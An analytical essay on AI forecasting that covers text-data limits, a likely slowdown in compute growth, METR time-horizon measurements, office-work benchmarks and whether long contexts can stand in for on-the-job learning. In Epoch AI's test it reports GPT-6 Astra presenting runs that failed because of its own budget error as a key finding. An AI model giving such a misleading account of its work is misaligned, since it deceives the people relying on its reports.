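Compute is useful for pre-training only if there is enough text to train on. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text several times. Epoch expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

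The rule of 20 tokens per weight gives a similar date. Under that rule, a run the size of Grok 4 needs about 41 trillion tokens, the 2028 run in the table's first row needs about 460 trillion, and the 2030 run needs about 2,300 trillion. If compute grows fivefold a year, the requirement passes 300 trillion around the start of 2028. Companies that train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run would reach 300 trillion sooner.

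Running out of text would not stop progress. Under Hoffmann's scaling formula, with its published constants, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a loss only about 0.04 higher than the same model trained on unlimited text. This suggests that the model would already have most of the benefit of more text. But nobody has tested the formula at this scale, and small differences in loss can matter, as Gopher and Chinchilla showed.

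Companies also have two partial substitutes for human-written text. The first is synthetic data, for example when a model rewrites a textbook in several styles or writes out solutions that a program then checks. Synthetic data can make existing knowledge easier to learn, but it can't add facts about the world that neither the model nor its sources contain. The second is reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task instead of on written examples. This produces plenty of tokens, but it requires varied tasks with reliable checks, which are scarce.

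### Do the odds fall after 2030?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that the yearly odds of a breakthrough are highest now because growth in compute will slow. Companies have spent more each year, taken a larger share of the chips and trained for longer, and none of these increases can continue indefinitely. If progress depends on exponential growth in compute, each year now brings more progress than a year in the 2030s will, so a breakthrough that has not come by about 2030 may take much longer.

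*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from the time of GPT-4.5, makes a particularly strong version of this argument. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. If annual spending stopped growing and only chips improved, compute would grow 1.49x a year, and a fivefold increase would take about four years instead of one.

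Amodei accepts that growth in compute must eventually slow to a rate the economy can support. He told Patel that compute was growing 3x a year, whereas the economy might grow 10–20% a year even with powerful AI. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share, keeping up 4x growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output.

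Progress also comes from better methods, including better data. In the same analysis that covers the length of training runs, Epoch AI estimates that these reduce the compute needed for a given result by 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x. Combined with 5x annual growth in compute, that makes effective compute grow 15x a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about 40% of that growth, with a range of roughly 30% to 53%. The share would be only 22% under Han and Patel's small-scale estimate of 1.57x a year.

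Suppose, as a simple model, that the chance of transformative AI is now 20% a year and depends on how fast effective compute grows. If compute growth fell to 1.49x a year while methods kept improving 3x a year, progress would continue at about 55% of its current speed and the yearly chance would be about 12%. With Han and Patel's figure, it would be about 9%. If improvement in methods slowed as much as compute growth, because researchers had less new hardware for experiments, the chance would fall to about 5%.

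The odds would therefore fall considerably, but the decline would be gradual, and transformative AI could still arrive after 2030. If the world has 200 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2028 and then adds 100 a year, the total still grows by 50% in 2029 and 33% in 2030, before counting any improvement in the chips. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029.

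Current investment makes the slowdown less certain, but the reason for expecting one remains. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. In a deliberately naive calculation, You and Bye find that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the current world economy in about six years. Revenue growth close to that could pay for much more compute after 2030, but it would require AI to be already transforming the economy. If AI disappoints, investors will probably cut spending, so compute growth is most likely to be slowest if the insiders have already been wrong about something else.

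## Do rising test scores mean AI can do real jobs?

Rising test scores show that AI can do more and more well-specified work that a computer can check. They are much weaker evidence that it can do a whole job. On the best-known test, the newest models complete tasks that take a skilled person about a week. On office work, however, the best models still fall short of an ordinary employer's standard. Premise 4 of the insiders' case, that the gains carry over to real work, depends on how this gap closes.

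### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. It then gives the model software tools, lets it try each task six times, checks the attempts for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write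 the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 80%.

GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), which implies that k is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

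A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. One employer might therefore be able to rely on it completely while another, with work of the same length, could not use it at all.

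METR also times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon can be less than a day's work for that employee.

### The newest values

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in early 2026 (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026). METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

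Growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The individual values are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model fails so few tasks, it is hard to tell how long a task must be before the model fails regularly. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the task set "nearly saturated". In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The set had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

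METR's November update added much longer tasks, so the new value of about a week isn't simply an extrapolation beyond the old set. But according to the update's full title, the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Long tasks are expensive to test on people, and METR more often has to guess how long they take people.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons would be growing faster than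 measured.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some past doublings of AI time horizons took little improvement, and a straight line through all the doublings does not show this.

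### When would AI reach a month?

If the newest 50% horizon is 40 hours and a working month is 167 hours, the horizon must double about 2.1 more times to reach a month. If the 50% horizon is still 5.5 times the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is 7.3 hours today and must double 4.5 times to reach a month. The table counts from 20 November 2026 and compares the newest doubling time with the historical one of about seven months.

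| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 80% | March 2028 | July 2029 |

The date varies by two years depending on the choice of doubling time and success rate. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, since doubling or halving the starting value shifts each date by one doubling time. If the newest value were as uncertain as Opus 4.6's, the dates calculated from the two ends of its range would be 13 months apart at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one.

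The curve may account for part of the gap between the two rows. METR (2026) warned in March that failures on very easy tasks strongly affect its curve and tend to make it too shallow. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied here, then at the faster rate 80% success would come three months after 50% success, instead of nearly nine.

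### Why forecasters wanted something else

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) still considered the time horizon the best single evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought that relying on it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought it would need from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

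Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. Under the table's assumptions, the 80% horizon would reach a working year around April 2029 if it doubled steadily every 3.6 months. A time-horizon forecast can match Kokotajlo's August median of November 2027 only if the doubling time shrinks or the requirement is lowered, and both are largely matters of judgment.

The AI Futures Project therefore added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made the programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1x doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20x speedup. Those estimates put the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

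### Programmers on their own projects

Speedups from AI are hard to measure, partly because users can misjudge them. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but early-2025 models slowed them down by 19%, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

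Taking 19% longer means working at about 0.84 times the normal speed. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, developers worked at 1.04 to 1.2 times the normal speed with AI. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR thinks those numbers are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The improvement is probably real, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Developers mistook a slowdown for a speedup in 2025, so it is hard to know how accurate the 4x average speedup that Anthropic staff reported in an April 2026 survey is.

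A capable model can slow someone down partly because its work takes time to check. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking the AI's attempt takes r minutes, and the person has to do the whole task themselves if the attempt is wrong. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the average time is r + (1 − p) × 60 minutes. At a 50% success rate, the average is 45 minutes if checking takes 15 minutes, which saves 15 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 80 minutes, which is 20 minutes longer than doing the task without AI.

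Automatic scoring can overstate how much of a model's work is usable. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, human maintainers rejected half of the AI code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, because the changes were of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passes the tests 80% of the time produces an acceptable change only about 40% of the time.

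### Tests on office and freelance work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff scored the results against the standard they would expect from an employee, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their results if an employee had submitted them. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key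 finding about the models. Despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart.

A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch later repeated the test with these two newer models, and again no model met the standard. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, but few other tests apply an actual employer's standard.

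ORGWorld tests whether a model can complete a simulated nine-hour workday in which its responsibilities change and it must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Of 18 models, Fable 5.2 did best, completing 69.6% of the days, and Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 55.4%. Thirteen models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Scores vary so much between models that a single score for AI in general would mean little. An employee who failed three days in ten would not keep the job, but Fable 5.2's result suggests that it is not far from being useful with supervision.

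The available numbers for paid freelance work are older. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cites results in which the best system automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. Today's models would probably do much better, so these results mainly show how far benchmark scores could diverge from performance on paid work in 2025.

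Test designers also choose which jobs count. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Its designers left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted to track the fields where frontier AI will matter most. That is a sensible way to compare the best models, but a high score would be weak evidence about the share of all jobs that AI could do.

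Companies' own records are closer to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their companies. For the same models, at 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also puts the best METR-style 80% horizon in September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes.

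The exact ratios are uncertain. Naam reconstructed the METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using the 7.3 hours assumed in the table above would lower the ratio of 133 to about 36. Some real requests may also be impossible to complete, for example because a file is missing. If 15% are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Still, only a large error could eliminate a gap of this size.

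### Mathematicians before video editors

GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace Patel's video editor. This has at least three possible explanations: the tests favour work that can be checked, companies are slow to adopt AI, or the models lack some ability the job requires.

Mathematics is the extreme case of checkable work. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem and makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996%. A proof-checking program can discard the failed attempts with very little computation, and one correct proof settles the question permanently. A video editor, by contrast, has to deliver a good cut of every episode, and somebody has to watch each attempt to judge it. A model could therefore be excellent at mathematics and useless as an editor even if a single attempt at each had the same chance of success.

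The 2026 results are still strong evidence about ability. Repeated attempts help only if a model can sometimes produce the right idea, and checking could not get a Millennium Prize proof out of a system that could only repeat familiar arguments. The results make it hard to maintain that today's models can't reason or discover anything new. They are less informative about other abilities, and models rank differently even in mathematics and software, two fields where computers can check the work. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but its 164 on the software index was behind Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

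METR now tests models' judgment directly. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons also vary widely between fields. METR (2026) noted in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, partly because models saw poorly. That weakness is shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

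Benchmarks mostly test tasks whose results can be checked. This explains why the scores mislead people, but not why AI isn't yet doing the jobs. Companies use RL to train models on the same kinds of task, so the models really are better at them. A fairer test would mostly reveal weaknesses that the usual scores hide. Whether those weaknesses or slow adoption limits AI's effect on the economy is a separate dispute.

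Amodei emphasises slow adoption, but Patel argued in late 2025 that this was an excuse for missing abilities. In his view, companies would quickly take on an AI that really worked like a human employee, because it could read their documents in minutes and would be less risky to hire than a person.

The evidence from 2026 mostly favours Patel. Patel wanted an AI editor, needed no lawyer's approval and tried hard to make the models useful. When AI does a job well enough, at least some customers adopt it very quickly. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in February 2026, nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

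But a podcaster, an AI research group and programmers are unusually willing to try AI. A hospital or a bank would have to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so it might take years to start using a model that already met its standards. Slow adoption may therefore matter more later, once models can do more jobs. Transforming the economy would take the time researchers need to develop the missing abilities plus the time organisations need to put them to use.

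Epoch's results suggest that the economic effect could also come in jumps. A model that rises from 40% to 65% of an employer's standard may save little labour, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. The employer can stop checking only after the last few points, which look small on a graph. Some of the missing abilities, such as seeing a screen clearly, are improving with each release. But a model could score higher on any of these tests and still not retain what it learns, as Patel wants an editor to do.

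## Must AI learn on the job, or is a long context enough?

A long context is probably enough for work whose background is already written down, which includes much of programming. Nobody has shown that it is enough for jobs that people learn over months through feedback. In July 2026, the models that Epoch AI tested did not improve at all when they practised an unfamiliar board game, but by the end of the year a few newer models improved almost as much as people, without any change to their weights. This makes branch (b) of premise 5, that transformative AI can do without continual learning, more plausible than it was when Patel and Amodei argued about it that February.

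### Why experience makes workers valuable

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that people are useful at work less for raw intelligence than for the ability to build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model may start out better than a new employee and still be worth much less after six months. Patel therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who thought companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on those tasks is fairly easy to collect. Patel guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in that case.

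In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel treated the companies' spending on practice environments, such as those for Excel, as a sign that models can't learn on the job. Patel argued that most of this practice is pointless if models will soon learn as people do, so if it is necessary, human-like learning can't be close.

A company might expect models to learn on the job in three years and still pay to train them on Excel now, because customers will pay for the skill in the meantime. Teaching a skill once, during training, is also cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

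Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist described recent work that involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute that, but the laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and the biologist will soon have another small task that is just as specific to the lab. Building a training set for each task would take more work than it saved, whereas a human assistant would need only an explanation and a few corrections.

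Robotics has the same problem. People can learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little practice, so the hardware is not the main obstacle. But developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

### How much experience does a model need?

All these examples concern sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. Amodei agrees that there is a real gap. He told Patel that models train on trillions of tokens, and no human sees trillions of words. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day, or about 40,000 tokens, takes in about 290 million tokens by the age of 20. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many.

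Amodei calls this a genuine puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. A network starts with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure from evolution. He therefore places training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how quickly a trained model picks up something new within its context window than to compare pre-training with a childhood. Amodei thinks models are very good at learning in context.

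In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel a reason to doubt the evolutionary explanation. Evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those skills are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concluded that people have a better way of learning, and that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. He would expect another student, who does well after only 100 hours, to have the better career.

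Sutton goes further, and has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the page for a podcast interview with the two founders, summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton reckons language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The hypothesis is a good argument against relying on what a model knew when its training ended, but it doesn't show that the updates have to go into the weights. An agent with frozen weights can also keep its picture current by reading and taking notes.

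Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that people and models differ in degree. Greenblatt's best guess is that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that other weaknesses usually mattered more than the lack of on-the-job learning. In mid-2025, models failed to match a programmer given three hours for a task, which is too little time for learning on the job to explain much of the gap.

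In the same reply, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person while using about as much computation as a brain, companies would already have enough compute to make it vastly superhuman. AI therefore doesn't have to match people's sample efficiency to overtake them, because it can make up for some of the difference with more data and compute.

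Copying helps too. A reader of Patel's December essay suggested that AI might need a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies could gather the experience at once. This would work for jobs that many companies have in common, such as answering customers' questions. The reader conceded that it would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Low sample efficiency is therefore most damaging where experience is rare, as in war, or belongs to a single workplace, as with the biologist's slides, which only one laboratory produces.

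### Can reading replace experience?

Amodei's main evidence that models can do without learning on the job is programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and unfamiliarity with the company's codebase is not among the main complaints he hears about Claude Code. A new programmer might need six months to understand a large codebase, but the model reads it into the context window and starts work. Amodei imagines an AI video editor working similarly. It would look at Patel's earlier interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions online, ask Patel and the staff questions, and then do the job.

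Patel replied that programming is a special case, because a codebase serves as an external memory and few other jobs have one. That seems right. A codebase contains the product itself, usually a record of every change to it, and often tests that fail when somebody breaks an old requirement. An editor's files contain the finished episodes, and perhaps the discarded footage, but not the reason for dropping a joke. But even programmers leave a lot unrecorded. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

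Employers could also write more down. If AI editors were good enough to be worth the trouble, a podcast host could record every conversation with the human editors and give the AI the transcripts. Most companies have had little reason to keep such records, since human employees pick up the same information by being in the room.

But missing records can't explain all the failures. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style when it produced its cluttered chart. Patel's clip-choosing task was entirely in text, and he was willing to explain what was wrong with the results. In both cases the information was available, but the model did not learn from it how to do the task well. A longer context window would not fix that by itself. Amodei's argument also depends on models learning more from what is already in the window.

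### What a long context costs

The simplest way to give a model months of experience is to keep all of it in the context window. The difficulty is memory. When a language model reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares that token with every earlier key and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The model stores all the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The storage needed for each token is

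bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. A head is one of several separate comparisons each layer makes, and the head size is the length of each list.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and it normally uses 2 bytes per value. Its keys and values therefore take up 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about half a megabyte, per token. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open model from December 2024, compresses its keys and values to about 70 kilobytes per token. The table applies both figures to an AI employee that takes in 40,000 tokens a day. The table is only an illustration, because both models' context windows are far too short to hold a month of tokens.

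| Experience | Tokens | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 40,000 | 21 gigabytes | 3 gigabytes |
| One month | 1.2 million | 0.6 terabytes | 0.08 terabytes |
| Six months | 7.3 million | 3.8 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
| Three years | 44 million | 23 terabytes | 3 terabytes |

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a month of experience in the Llama model would fill eight chips and three years would fill more than 280. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, the memory alone costs $16 an hour for a month's experience, which is comparable to a low wage, and about $570 an hour for three years', which is more than almost any employee earns. Each AI employee needs its own store of experience, whereas many users can share one copy of the model's weights.

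Computation also increases with context length. Once the Llama model's context is longer than about 100,000 tokens, comparing a new token with the earlier ones takes more arithmetic than the rest of the model's work on it. With a month of experience in the window, each new token would take about 13 times as many operations as with an almost empty window, and with three years, about 450 times as many.

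Designers can shrink this store in several ways. In Llama 3.1, 128 heads already share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes the store 16 times smaller. Developers can also round each value to a single byte, or limit most layers to recent text. The most drastic designs replace the growing store with a memory of fixed size, but the model then forgets old details again to make room for new ones.

The figure of 40,000 tokens a day is based on how much a person hears and reads, but working agents use far more. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a board game test, models fill a 250,000-token context several times in a single game, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. At that rate, a month of full-time work would take at least 20 million tokens. Even DeepSeek's design would need well over a terabyte for that many tokens.

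### Do models use the whole window?

A long context helps only if the model uses it well. Patel pointed out to Amodei that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo between 2020 and 2023, but stayed in roughly the same range for the next two years. People also report that models get worse at considering the whole context when it becomes very long.

Amodei said there was "nothing preventing longer contexts from working" and called making them work an engineering problem. He said quality drops when a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use long ones, and that the remedy is to train on long contexts and find the memory to serve them. Patel wondered whether longer training examples would mean fewer of them for the same compute, but they did not resolve the question.

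Epoch AI's board game provides some evidence on whether a longer context helps. When an agent's context reaches a set length, the system replaces most of it with a summary, a step known as compaction. In August 2026, Epoch AI ran five models with compaction at 250,000 tokens and again at about 90% of each model's maximum, which was usually between 880,000 and 950,000. Four of the five did better with the shorter setting, even though the longer one preserves more of the original text. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.3 for GPT-5.5. The fifth model, Claude Fable 5, did 11.9 points better with the longer setting.

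By September, Epoch AI had still found that only the Claude Fable models benefited significantly from the longer setting. This fits Amodei's explanation quite well, because a difference between models suggests that the cause is how companies train them rather than a fixed limit of the technology. But the figures come from one game, and Epoch AI does not know why the Fable models differ.

### Notes, summaries and retrieval

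Keeping everything in the window is expensive, so most agents keep only selected information. Compaction does this automatically. An agent can also write notes in files and reread them later, or use retrieval, which means searching a large store of old material and copying the relevant passages into the window. The weakness of notes and summaries is that the agent has to decide what is important before it knows what it will need. Patel expected notes and summaries to be especially brittle outside programming, where more of what people learn is hard to put into words.

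OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem in GPT-6 Astra. If Astra's notes leave out a requirement or a test result, the model can search earlier messages and tool output for it. This could have saved the improvement that Claude Code undid, if someone had typed the reason for it and the model had searched for it.

An AI agent that updates its memory as it works can do worse than one that doesn't. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent that repairs code and saves useful instructions as it goes. An instruction from one type of task could hurt the agent's work on another. When the agent retrieved only instructions from the same type of task, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816, with everything else held fixed. In a larger set of 27 trials, the agent scored 0.063 higher with memory sorted by task type than with a single shared memory, and 0.055 higher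 than with a memory that was never updated. The shared memory therefore led to a score 0.008 lower than never updating the memory.

Giving agents new tools can also make them worse at old tasks. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gradually gave agents more tools, written skills and specialist helpers. Some agents then failed at tasks they had previously solved, although their weights had not changed. In the worst case, the measure of lost performance reached 34.7%. Freezing the weights prevents catastrophic forgetting inside the network but doesn't guarantee that the whole system keeps its old abilities.

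Training can make models better at using notes. The start-up Engram reports in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) that it gave models a fixed set of good notes, then used reinforcement learning to teach them when to read the notes and when to check the original documents. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat frontier models that had the same notes. Engram sells this kind of technology and tested it on only three collections of material. Still, the result suggests that some of the disappointing scores for notes reflect a lack of practice in using them.

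### Measuring what experience adds

A test of learning has to separate what a system has learned from what it could already do, and many tests of AI memory don't. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that in these tests a model answers questions about old conversations or documents, which measures whether it can find information in its history. This doesn't show that the model became more capable along the way.

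*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, using sequences of problems in six fields: software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, databases, sales forecasting and poker. The problems in each sequence share a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by working through them. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

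In the database task, for example, a model answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The model can send up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its reward is the share it doesn't use. A good learner works out the conventions early and soon needs very few queries. Halfway through, the database changes to new table names and formats, so the learner also has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

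Each system attempts every problem twice, once with its experience of the earlier problems and once from a fresh start. The normalised gain is

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six tasks.

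| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Notepad that the model updates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Everything stays in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
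| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad that the model updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context works better than special memory systems. Their results clearly support this for the playbook and GPT-5.4's notepad, but less clearly for Mem0, which had the same gain as full context with the same model but a lower total reward (15.1% compared with 20.1%, on a scale that starts from GPT-5.4's score without experience). The result is encouraging for Amodei because the simplest form of in-context learning did best, although it achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement.

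More capable models were not always better learners. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with everything in context, less than the smaller Sonnet, although the margins of error overlap. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 6.2%. If learning from experience came automatically with general ability, the more capable models should have gained more.

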